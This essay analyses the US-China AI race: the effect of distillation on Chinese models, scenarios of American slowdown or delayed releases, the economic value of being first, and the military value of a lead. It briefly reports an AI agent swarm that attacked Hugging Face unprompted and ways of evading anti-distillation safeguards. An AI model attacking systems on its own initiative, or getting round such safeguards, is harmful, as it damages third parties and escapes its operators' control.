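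There is even less evidence on distillation. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its own R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment of this kind, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows that distillation can work very well, but DeepSeek was copying its own model, with full access to its reasoning, and the small model was far below the frontier. Saif Khan told the newspaper that without distillation the gap could almost double, which agrees with IFP. But Khan has written with IFP's Tim Fist, so this may not be an independent estimate.

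Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Nobody outside those companies knows what they did with all of it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the impact of the campaigns Anthropic had disclosed to be very mixed. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

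People who disagree about the size of the effect mostly disagree about reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. American companies now use more than half their computing power for it and related techniques, according to Hindustan Times, and a company that copies the resulting skills avoids much of that computation. But Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks copied data mostly gives a model a start, and that the big gains come from the copying company's own reinforcement learning. If Beren is right, losing access to American models would hurt Chinese companies less than IFP's figures imply.

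Distillation is only one way to benefit from a leader's work. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another rider. A company a few months behind can buy training data and practice environments after their price has fallen, and can skip experiments that others have shown to fail. Ideas also spread through gossip, published hints and staff who change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also points to industrial espionage and smuggled chips. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from American work.

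### If American companies had less computing power

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. In the first, the government restricts what companies may use, for example by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the US would then lose a sizable part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

Extending IFP's figures shows why. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power would by itself produce a 13-month gap, halving the advantage would shorten that gap by about 3.25 months. The effect on the actual gap depends on how much Chinese companies recover by copying. They might always recover half of the gap that computing power alone would produce, or they might always recover 6.5 months.

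| Computing power the US gives up | US advantage left | Gap without copying | Gap if copying recovers half | Gap if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Three-quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

Recovering half is more plausible as the gap shrinks, because a follower close behind finds less worth copying. But if computing power matters as much as Astral Codex Ten's upper figure suggests, halving it would shorten the lead by about seven months before counting any change in copying, and most of the lead could be lost.

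A cap on American computing power would shrink the lead more than a one-off cut. Heffernan cites an IFP forecast that the computing power available to China will grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later. If American computing power did not grow that year, the gap without copying would shrink by about three months, and it would keep shrinking each year the cap stayed in place.

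Limits on automated research are harder to assess, because IFP's method extrapolates from a period when people did the research. If AI is already speeding up AI research, as Amodei believes, a country that gave up automated research would lose ground faster once its rival's models could do it. That may not be far off. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States, and has probably borrowed most, in autonomous coding, the skill that automated research needs most.

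Catching up is still easier than overtaking. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare the follower to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never passes it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seems to take the problem seriously. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, and Chinese media reported him as saying that copying would make it difficult to truly surpass Claude. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

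IFP estimates that if China had nobody to copy, it would be 13 months behind a United States moving at full speed. The United States could therefore fall more than 6.5 months behind its own schedule before China overtook it, but probably not the full 13, since Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned and might find shortcuts of their own. DeepSeek is known for doing more with fewer chips, but ChinaTalk doubts that this would be decisive, because laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and American companies also adopt Chinese discoveries.

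### If American companies released their models later

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but hold each model back for longer to test it. If they wait an extra six months, Chinese companies get access to those models six months later. If Chinese companies depend heavily on the models, their own progress is delayed by a similar amount. The gap between publicly released American and Chinese models would then stay about the same, while the best models inside American laboratories would be further ahead.

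Delaying releases could not extend the true lead indefinitely. ChinaTalk expects that Chinese companies would be about 13 or 14 months behind if they could not draft off American models at all, so a delay could add at most four or five months to a nine-month lead. It would probably add less, because spies and departing employees can pass on information before a model is released.

This kind of delay also does less for safety. It would keep a dangerous model from the public for longer, but as ChinaTalk acknowledges, it would not slow the growth of capabilities. A company could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. American customers would wait longer, and the companies would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals.

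### What happens if copying stops anyway

Both scenarios depend on China still having something to copy, which American companies are already trying to prevent. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

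These figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure access to data, not Chinese progress. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. It also describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, much of what a model does stays visible because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine. A Chinese company can train on those actions and then run its own reinforcement learning.

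If the safeguards do hold, the American lead should grow without any delay in releases, which would give the United States more time to spend on safety. But an American slowdown would no longer hold China back as much, because China would have stopped relying on American advances.

There are some early signs of an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes unnamed sources who say that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of the safeguards. However, Z.ai released a smaller model that month that it says performs as well as much larger ones. Another source says Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

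A US rule that took effect on 19 November could cause this, because it requires licences for large-scale rentals of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Heffernan reports that, by IFP's count, rented chips would make up 2.8 million of China's 8.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. At the rate IFP's figures imply, losing them all would add a little under two months to the gap. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that safeguards against distillation affect updates to existing models first, while limits on computing power mainly affect new flagship models. The two measures arrived within months of each other, so it will be hard to tell how much either one contributed to a later delay.

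### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei writes that if democracies slow down on their own by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He also thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger from AI. By his reasoning, American companies with a lead of seven to nine months could not take that long without falling behind, unless China slowed down too or their lead grew. Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in chip controls, but it has a commercial interest in both.

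His condition is stricter than necessary if he counts every month of American delay as a month of lead lost. If China lost one month of progress for every three months of American delay, a nine-month lead would last through a delay of 13.5 months. The condition also sets only a maximum delay, so a country could meet it but still use up its whole lead and finish level with its rival, which few people in Washington would accept.

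Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance centre GovAI, asked people there how large a lead would be enough for them to accept slowing down. Several had said that stricter chip controls and measures against distillation would make them more comfortable with it, but none had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and quotes Amodei's advice to keep the lead "as large as possible". Someone who follows that advice literally will never slow down, because slowing down uses up the lead.

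Qian thinks the reluctance to name a number has more to do with anxiety than with capabilities. The Chinese advantages people point to would matter little during a short slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use it on. It trains many excellent researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. That figure covers only people who had already moved, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of China's top researchers now stay at home. Still, neither advantage would change the frontier within a few months.

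Some people would still want a long lead even if the frontier were measured better. Astral Codex Ten predicts that China will accept being a year or two behind in models and compensate by putting AI into robots, drones and factories faster. On that view, the United States needs better models just to stay level overall, and the size of the lead it needs depends on how quickly each country puts its models to use.

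## What a country's living standards owe to being first

A country can gain from adopting AI and from having companies that sell it to everyone else. Only the gain from selling depends on being ahead, and economists have much better estimates of the gain from adoption.

### What using AI is worth

Most forecasts concern total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize that year, published a method that multiplies four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks worth automating, the average saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the income from the tasks. Others have since borrowed the method, including Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put in their own numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the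 two versions.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the income | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain after ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The second result is about ten times the first, and the largest single reason is that they differ on how many tasks AI could affect. Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate since. In June 2026 he expected a productivity gain of about 0.55 per cent and a GDP gain of 1 to 1.5 per cent over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026). The forecast assumes that firms can profitably automate only about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term, a figure he calls "no more than a guesstimate" in Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*.

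A forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, falls between these two. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. He starts from the same research on tasks as Acemoglu but finds that AI could affect 40 per cent of the economy instead of 20, mainly because he includes tasks that AI could do 50 to 90 per cent of, which Acemoglu leaves out. He expects the boost to annual growth to peak at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fade, because most firms that can profit from AI will already be using it.

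Both low forecasts have the same weakness. The studies Arnon uses for cost savings found gains of roughly 10 to 55 per cent, but several of them tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 or early coding assistants, which are far weaker than today's models. He expects the savings to grow from 25 per cent on average to 40 per cent over the coming decades, but he leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation. People who expect very fast growth are counting on both.

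*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, shows that AI's economic effects depend heavily on how fast it progresses. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15 per cent a year. But nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in that scenario and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, so the growth is not a simple gain in living standards. The paper does not say which scenario is most likely.

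Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI's abilities are exploding, but consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 or 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. Growth above 10 per cent would require several things at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on whatever AI makes cheap. If people spend more on things that AI can't produce, such as personal care or land, those things limit growth. Even 4.7 per cent a year would double incomes in 15 years.

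Little of this has shown up in the statistics so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had a small effect on American productivity, and attribute the recent pickup to factors that predate generative AI. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford disagrees. He puts productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, nearly double its average over the past decade, and thinks firms are starting to benefit from years of reorganisation. The Decoder's article *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* says the growth may come from building data centres instead of from using AI, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. One year of strong growth can't settle the question, and Brynjolfsson himself says it takes several quarters to confirm a trend.

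GDP also leaves out some of what people value. In a large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, AI-supported screening found more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with much less work for the radiologists. Hardly any of that benefit appears in GDP, where finding a cancer early may even count as less spending on treatment. Sweden did not need a lead in AI to get this benefit; it used software from a Dutch company.

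### What a year's delay would cost

If the benefit of AI grows for some years and then levels off, a one-year delay shifts the whole curve a year later, and the losses add up to one year of the full benefit. If AI eventually makes a country 1.5 per cent richer, the delay costs 1.5 per cent of one year's income in total, or between five and six days of income.

If AI permanently raises the growth rate, the loss continues indefinitely, because the economy stays a year behind where it would have been. The table shows four cases. In the last two, growth without AI is 2 per cent a year.

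| Benefit of AI | Income lost each year | Lost over ten years, in days of income |
|---|---|---|
| GDP 1.5% higher after ten years (Acemoglu) | 0.15% | 5 |
| Productivity 6.8% higher after ten years (Aghion and Bunel) | 0.68% | 25 |
| Growth of 4.5% a year instead of 2% | 2.4% | 87 |
| Growth of 15% a year instead of 2% | 11.3% | 413 |

A household with an income of $80,000 would lose about $1,200 over ten years in the first row and about $5,400 in the second. The last row is based on the growth rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario lasting for a decade, which they do not predict. If it did, a year's delay would cost more than a year's income. Someone who expects explosive growth therefore has a strong economic reason to oppose delay, but someone who shares Acemoglu's view has almost none.

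These sums are also based on people giving up all the benefits of AI for a year. Slowing the development of new models would cost much less. As a rough guide, Arnon's forecast of a 3.7 per cent gain by 2075 would fall to about 2.3 per cent if AI tools never improved and the average saving stayed at 25 per cent instead of rising to 40, with all else unchanged. So nearly two-thirds of the gain could come from tools of the kind that already existed in 2025. A one-year pause in improving them would delay only the other 1.4 per cent, at a total cost of about five days' income spread over several decades. If the forecast were higher, more of the gain would come from future models, and a pause would cost more.

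The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how technologies from steamships to personal computers spread between countries, and found that late adoption accounts for a substantial part of the gap between rich and poor countries. But the delays in their data often lasted decades, whereas the Chinese and American AI frontiers are several months apart. Their work is a strong argument against a country refusing to use AI. It is much weaker evidence about which country should invent it, since most of the countries that adopted these technologies early and grew rich had not invented them.

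### Who needs the best model

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, doubts that the ordinary economy needs the most advanced AI models. In a September interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), he compares AI laboratories to engineers who keep building faster cars. A car that does 500 miles an hour matters to a racing driver, but for everyone else it is no better than one that does 100. He thinks the best model will matter for cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research, but that everyone else can increasingly manage with a much less capable one. He thinks the effect on the wider economy depends on how people use AI in their jobs.

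Carollo and colleagues find that AI adoption is growing rapidly, but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. A firm that hasn't yet worked out how to use existing models loses little if the next one is delayed. *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column in Mint, makes this point with the example of a bank whose chatbot still can't sort out a funds transfer, even though OpenAI has released papers claiming to solve hundreds of open mathematics questions.

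Furman's comparison works less well if better models do new kinds of work instead of the same work faster. A model that could reliably run a project for a month would be worth far more to an ordinary firm than one that needed checking every hour. But the firm would benefit from using that model even if another country had built it. Furman's exception for research is also less of a problem than it seems, because a new drug or material helps patients and manufacturers in other countries too, though they may have to pay for a patent.

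### What the inventor keeps

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the social value of their innovations since the Second World War. Customers got nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices. If AI followed the same pattern, the country with the leading companies would gain only a little more from AI than the countries that bought from them.

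How much more a country gains by leading depends on how many of its companies' customers are abroad. Suppose AI is worth three times as much to the rest of the world as to the United States, and the leading companies serve everyone and keep 2 per cent of the value. If those companies are American, they earn the equivalent of 8 per cent of what AI is worth to the United States. If they are Chinese, the United States loses those earnings, but its users still keep 98 per cent of the value. If AI is worth 1.5 per cent of US GDP, Acemoglu's higher figure, leading rather than following is worth 0.12 per cent of GDP.

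The result depends heavily on Nordhaus's figure of 2 per cent for the share of value that companies keep. If the leading AI companies kept 10 per cent, leading would be worth 40 per cent of what AI is worth to the country, and following would leave it with 90 per cent. The two would be equal if the companies kept 20 per cent, and above that a country would gain more from owning the companies than from using what they sell. Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and many industries, so the share for a single technology could be well above it.

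Investors are betting that AI will be a winner-take-most market. Harvard Gazette quotes Furman as saying that the AI companies' valuations and spending are what one would expect in such a market, like Google's in search or Meta's in social networking. He thinks it far from certain that AI will be one. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but one person can use ChatGPT while a friend uses Claude, and so far switching between them is fairly easy. That makes it hard for any company to keep charging a high price.

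Free Chinese open-weight models add to the pressure on prices, although Brookings reports that American companies still earn far more direct revenue because they charge for most of their top models. Low prices leave less profit for whoever is ahead and more benefit for everybody else. Furman warns that a bear market and real problems in the credit system could follow if competition drives prices down or the productivity gains never come. Falling prices would hurt shareholders and lenders but leave AI's users better off.

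The profits still matter to the country that earns them, because they fund dividends and high salaries and generate tax. Furman says part-owners benefit most, since a company's market value determines how many of them receive millions or billions of dollars. But some of those owners live abroad, and companies can book profits in other countries, so less of the money stays at home than a national lead suggests. Building data centres also creates work, but it makes some goods more expensive for other buyers. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have climbed for the things data centres need, such as memory chips.

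Government revenue also depends on how productively a country uses AI. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which American productivity grows by 2.5 per cent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 per cent over the past decade. The federal deficit in 2035 would then be 3.7 per cent of GDP instead of 6.2 per cent. Arnon's estimate is far smaller, at $400 billion over ten years, and he calls it very preliminary. Both figures are for an economy that uses AI productively, and most of the extra tax would come from ordinary workers and firms. An American lead would add only the tax on whatever AI companies earned from being ahead.

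### How a rival's progress can make a country poorer

In 1994 the economist Paul Krugman argued that it is a mistake to talk about countries winning and losing as if they were companies. Coca-Cola's success comes largely at Pepsi's expense, and the two sell almost nothing to each other. Countries, however, are also each other's customers and suppliers, so when one becomes more productive, the others can buy better or cheaper goods from it and sell more to it. A country's living standards depend mainly on its own productivity, and a country cannot go out of business. Krugman accepted that fast-growing countries gain status and power, but he treated that as separate from living standards.

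Paul Samuelson argued in 2004 that if China becomes much better at making something the United States exports, the price of that export can fall and leave Americans permanently worse off than before. Trade may still be better for them than no trade, but they gain less from it. If China becomes better at making something the United States imports, Americans benefit because they pay less for it.

The United States exports AI, so the exception applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies sell AI worth 1 per cent of GDP to foreign customers and that Chinese competition halves the price. If they sell the same amount as before, the United States loses half a per cent of GDP each year. When prices fall at home, American companies lose what American customers gain, so the national total doesn't change. This kind of loss therefore can't exceed the value of foreign sales, and it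 will be small unless AI becomes one of the country's largest exports.

Samuelson's loss also begins when the rival catches up, well before it takes the lead. Free Chinese models a few months behind the frontier already limit what American companies can charge for all but their best work. Slowing down would add to the loss only by letting the rival compete for that work too. Someone worried about export income might reply that the best work earns most of the money, which is a fair point as long as customers keep paying several times more for a few months' advantage.

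### If the leader withholds its models

All of this assumes that the follower can get the leader's AI. The leader might refuse to sell it, sell it only to allies, or keep its best systems for its own companies. The United States already restricts China's access to the chips used for the best models, so China could plausibly do something similar in return if it led.

The loss would depend on how long the follower had to wait. It could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but would lack newer ones until its own laboratories or another supplier caught up. If that took seven months, Epoch's average for the gap between the two countries, the follower would lose about three days' income on Acemoglu's figure and about 14 days' on Aghion and Bunel's. If growth were 4.5 per cent instead of 2, a country that stayed seven months behind would be about 1.4 per cent poorer than the leader each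 year. These estimates are probably too high, since they assume that the whole economy falls behind, but only users of the newest models would notice.

The wait would be much longer for a country that had closed its laboratories. If rebuilding them took five years, the country would lose about a third of a year's income, based on Aghion and Bunel's figure. It would also have nobody who could quickly copy the leader's work, and it would be in a weaker position to negotiate access. So a country can give up first place with little loss to its living standards as long as it keeps the ability to build its own models. Without that ability, it would depend on its supplier.

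Furman thinks withholding can't work for long. He told the Harvard Gazette that it is almost impossible to stop knowledge in this field from spreading, and that the United States will learn from Chinese discoveries just as China learns from American ones. He thinks a country can protect a small edge at best. The American attempt to prevent distillation will test this. If hiding models' reasoning and restricting chips leave China much further behind, China could use the same methods if it took the lead, and the United States would have less reason to feel safe in second place.

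### If AI speeds up AI research

A country's living standards could also depend on being first if the first laboratory to build a fully self-improving model pulled permanently ahead. Mint's columnist says this is a common belief in the industry but thinks it unlikely. A leader might gain a month or two, but competitors could hire its staff or find their own techniques, and the lead has so far changed hands regularly. It may change hands less often once AI does most of the research.

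A fixed lead matters more the faster AI makes economies grow. Suppose two economies would each grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, and both get the same benefit from it, but one gets it seven months later. If AI raises growth to 15 per cent, the follower stays about 7 per cent poorer than the leader. If it raises growth to 100 per cent, as in the forecasts of yearly doublings that Moll and Imas criticise, the follower stays about a third poorer. A lead that hardly matters today would then be worth more than any forecast of AI's ordinary benefits, although the follower would still be getting richer faster than any country ever has.

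If the leader's research also runs faster than the follower's, the gap grows. A laboratory that makes two months of its rival's progress every month adds a year to its lead every year. The follower could still use older models, but it would fall further behind the ones the leader kept for itself. It might even become poorer than before if a much richer leader bid up the world price of energy or minerals.

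For that to affect living standards, better models have to raise output quickly, and Moll and Imas doubt that they will. They count automated research as only one of five assumptions behind explosive growth. A laboratory can improve its models in weeks, but its country still needs years to build power stations, reorganise hospitals and persuade customers to buy something different. That gives a country that is behind time to catch up or buy access. It has less time where a government can use a better model at once. Furman's main example is cyberattack and espionage, where he thinks the second-best model may not work.

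## What a lead is worth in military terms

A government can use a better model for espionage or cyberattack almost as soon as it has one. On a battlefield the same model is worth little until soldiers have equipment that runs it and know how to fight with it. Five things have to happen in turn:

1. **Capability.** A model has to do something useful in war, such as recognising vehicles or planning strikes. It may do this well in a laboratory and badly in smoke, under jamming or against decoys.
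2. **Integration.** Engineers have to connect it to sensors, weapons and radios. It may need a bigger computer than a small drone can carry, or commanders may not trust it.
3. **Doctrine.** Armed forces have to change how they organise, train and fight. They may fit the new system into their old methods instead.
4. **Numbers.** Factories have to turn out enough of the equipment. They may lack parts, workers or steady orders.
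5. **Battlefield effect.** The enemy has to suffer from all this faster than it can adapt. It may disperse, hide, jam the signals or build the same thing.

A lead in AI models is a head start on capability only. If a country is seven months ahead in models but takes two years longer than its rival over integration, doctrine and production, it will have a weapon that uses them 17 months after its rival does.

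### How armed forces absorb a new technology

Inventing a technology has often mattered less than working out how to use it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it at first valued carriers mainly as a base for planes that spotted targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval war. In the mid-19th century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move an army quickly. Other armies then reorganised to do the same.

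Horowitz argues that a first mover keeps its advantage longest when a technology is expensive, complex and purely military, like stealth. Commercial technologies spread faster because companies everywhere have a reason to copy them. In 2018 he left open which kind military AI would be, and today's frontier models have features of both. They are commercial products that customers can rent, but training one takes computing power that few companies can afford and that Washington limits through chip controls. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects AI's general usefulness to limit first-mover advantages in most applications.

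### AI in current wars

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports how AI affected American targeting in the war with Iran. The armed forces use a system called Maven to find targets. According to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, computer vision (an older kind of AI that recognises objects in images) raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. But American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is 7 per cent of the 5,000 staff could process, so finding targets was probably no longer what limited the campaign. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, adds that American forces have struggled to achieve favourable strategic results through the bombing.

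The AI on Ukraine's drones is much cheaper and far from the frontier. Guidance modules from one Ukrainian company cost $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though the strikes remained imprecise. Both armies have used the same line of American processors, which Russia buys through grey markets. Every drone still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. A few months' lead in frontier models would have made little difference to these drones, because they can't carry the computers that such models need.

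American forces have often had more trouble with doctrine and production than with the technology. In Iraq in 2006, pairing drones with Apache helicopters raised mission success rates from 80 to as much as 95 per cent. When the Army tried a similar pairing from 2014, it chose an ageing drone, the Shadow, which couldn't fly in some weather that the helicopters could. It treated the drone as an extra lookout for the helicopters' pilots. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025. The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline. In 2024 the captain of a warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen postponed an AI software update, unsure about using the system in combat.

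Steckler thinks a war with a power like China would remove many of these obstacles, but possibly too late to build the factories and retrain the units. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) also argues that America's shortfall in military AI is institutional, not technological. If they are right, better procurement and training would do more for American forces than a few extra months' lead in models. China's forces are harder to judge. RAND (2026) reports that they regard AI as central to their goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century, but no recent war has shown how close they are to it.

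### Numbers and adaptation

A large enough force can beat a better one. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines how AI could change the balance between quantity and quality. It uses Lanchester's square law, a First World War-era model in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. In an example from ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 300 aircraft that are each nine times as lethal as their opponents face 950 cheaper ones. The strengths are 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500, so the cheaper force wins, with about 300 aircraft left.

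The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any opponent, which favours the side with more aircraft. Under that assumption, it suggests that a modest lead in software would be easy to offset. If better AI doubled the effectiveness of each aircraft, a rival could cancel the gain by fielding 41 per cent more aircraft. A larger fleet need not cost more, either. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so three robotic fighters would cost 64 per cent as much as one J-20.

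China is well placed to compete on numbers, since Steckler reports that its drones make up over 80 per cent of the world's commercial market. Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, expects that the United States will not have an advantage in drones and AI similar to the one it had in stealth and precision weapons. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think that masses of cheap unmanned systems could help the United States deter or defeat an enemy with larger forces. But American industry would first have to build them in such numbers, which Replicator failed to achieve.

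Enemies also adapt. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Stephen Biddle of Columbia University estimates that Ukrainian artillery, helped by drones and guided shells, caused about eight Russian casualties per 100 rounds. The rate was about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle sees this as steady improvement rather than a revolution, because troops disperse, take cover and jam signals. Russia learned to jam the satellite guidance of American HIMARS rockets. His estimate relies on Ukraine's count of Russian casualties, so the true rate may be lower, which would strengthen his case. But the estimate covers only the first year and a half of the war. Ukraine now uses about 9,000 drones a day, and casualties per artillery round don't include those that drones cause on their own.

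The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* lists six inventions that Biddle said in 2004 had prompted premature claims of a revolution: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. The atom bomb is an awkward example because nuclear powers became much warier of fighting each other, even though armies went on fighting with tanks and infantry.

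### What a rival can copy

Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that rising states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", because they can copy what richer countries paid to develop. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, disputes this. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. Gilli and Gilli argue that China has struggled to build jet fighters to rival America's because modern weapons are so much more complex. Much of the knowledge needed to build them exists only as the experience of the people who do it. In an article for War on the Rocks, they cite former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that knowledge is hard to steal if it can't be written down.

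A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the finished product. Simple weapons are easy to copy too. Steckler describes how a small American company reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed attack drone on a $30 million contract it won in the summer of 2025. The copy was flying in combat less than a year later.

Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies much more to the submarines, aircraft and networks that a military connects to its AI than to the AI itself. If they are right, the United States would keep its advantage in complex weapons for years after losing its lead in models, and China could not overturn that advantage just by building a better model.

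### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks don't need factories, so a few months' lead in AI could matter more for them than for any other military use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, another RAND paper, Sulmeyer (2026) explains why cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects. Attackers have struggled to predict the results, work within complex secrecy rules and find enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help mainly by making up for the shortage of experts. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July fits this forecast, since it worked without a team of human hackers. But nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face, and a government that wants a predictable effect on a chosen target would have little use for such a weapon.

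The joint American and British government assessment of Kimi K3 put that model about six months behind in cyber capabilities. A six-month lead could be worth a lot or very little, depending on how quickly people repair their software. Suppose the leader's model finds flaws in widely used software, and the rival's model will find the same ones six months later. If the owners of a vulnerable system install repairs within three months, they are safe before the rival is ready. If they take a year, the rival has six months to attack. A country in second place has a worse problem, because the leader could exploit flaws for six months before that country's own model found them.

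These figures are invented, and evaluations measure how well a model performs assigned tasks, not whether a government could use it to cripple an enemy. The advantage may also shift towards defence. According to ScienceBlog, RAND argues that AI could write software with far fewer flaws, leaving attackers less to exploit. But attackers could also try to take over the AI that guards a network.

### The case that AGI would be decisive

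The military value of a lead could be far greater with AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises this view, but first sets out the reasoning behind it. AGI could do most or all human work, including research. Large groups of AGI systems working together could then speed up the economy and technology enormously, and whoever controlled them would have far better weapons than anyone else. If AGI also improved itself, the leader might get far ahead within months.

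Suppose AGI let its owner make ten years' progress in weapons technology in one year. If the leader got AGI seven months before its rival, it would make almost six years' progress in that time while the rival made seven months' worth, so it would be a little over five years ahead when the rival got AGI too. If progress were a hundred times faster than normal, the leader would be almost 58 years ahead, and its rival's forces might be as outdated as propeller planes against modern jets.

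The leader would have to use its new weapons or stop the rival's project within those seven months. Otherwise the rival would start advancing at the same speed and get each new weapon seven months after the leader did. Aschenbrenner's case is therefore strongest if AI progress is extremely fast and the leader can turn it into weapons almost at once.

### Reasons to doubt it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a state with very advanced AI might defeat one with today's AI, but they doubt that it would defeat one only slightly behind. If AI improves gradually, a state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite Brundage and Werner, who point out that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which makes pulling ahead harder than catching up.

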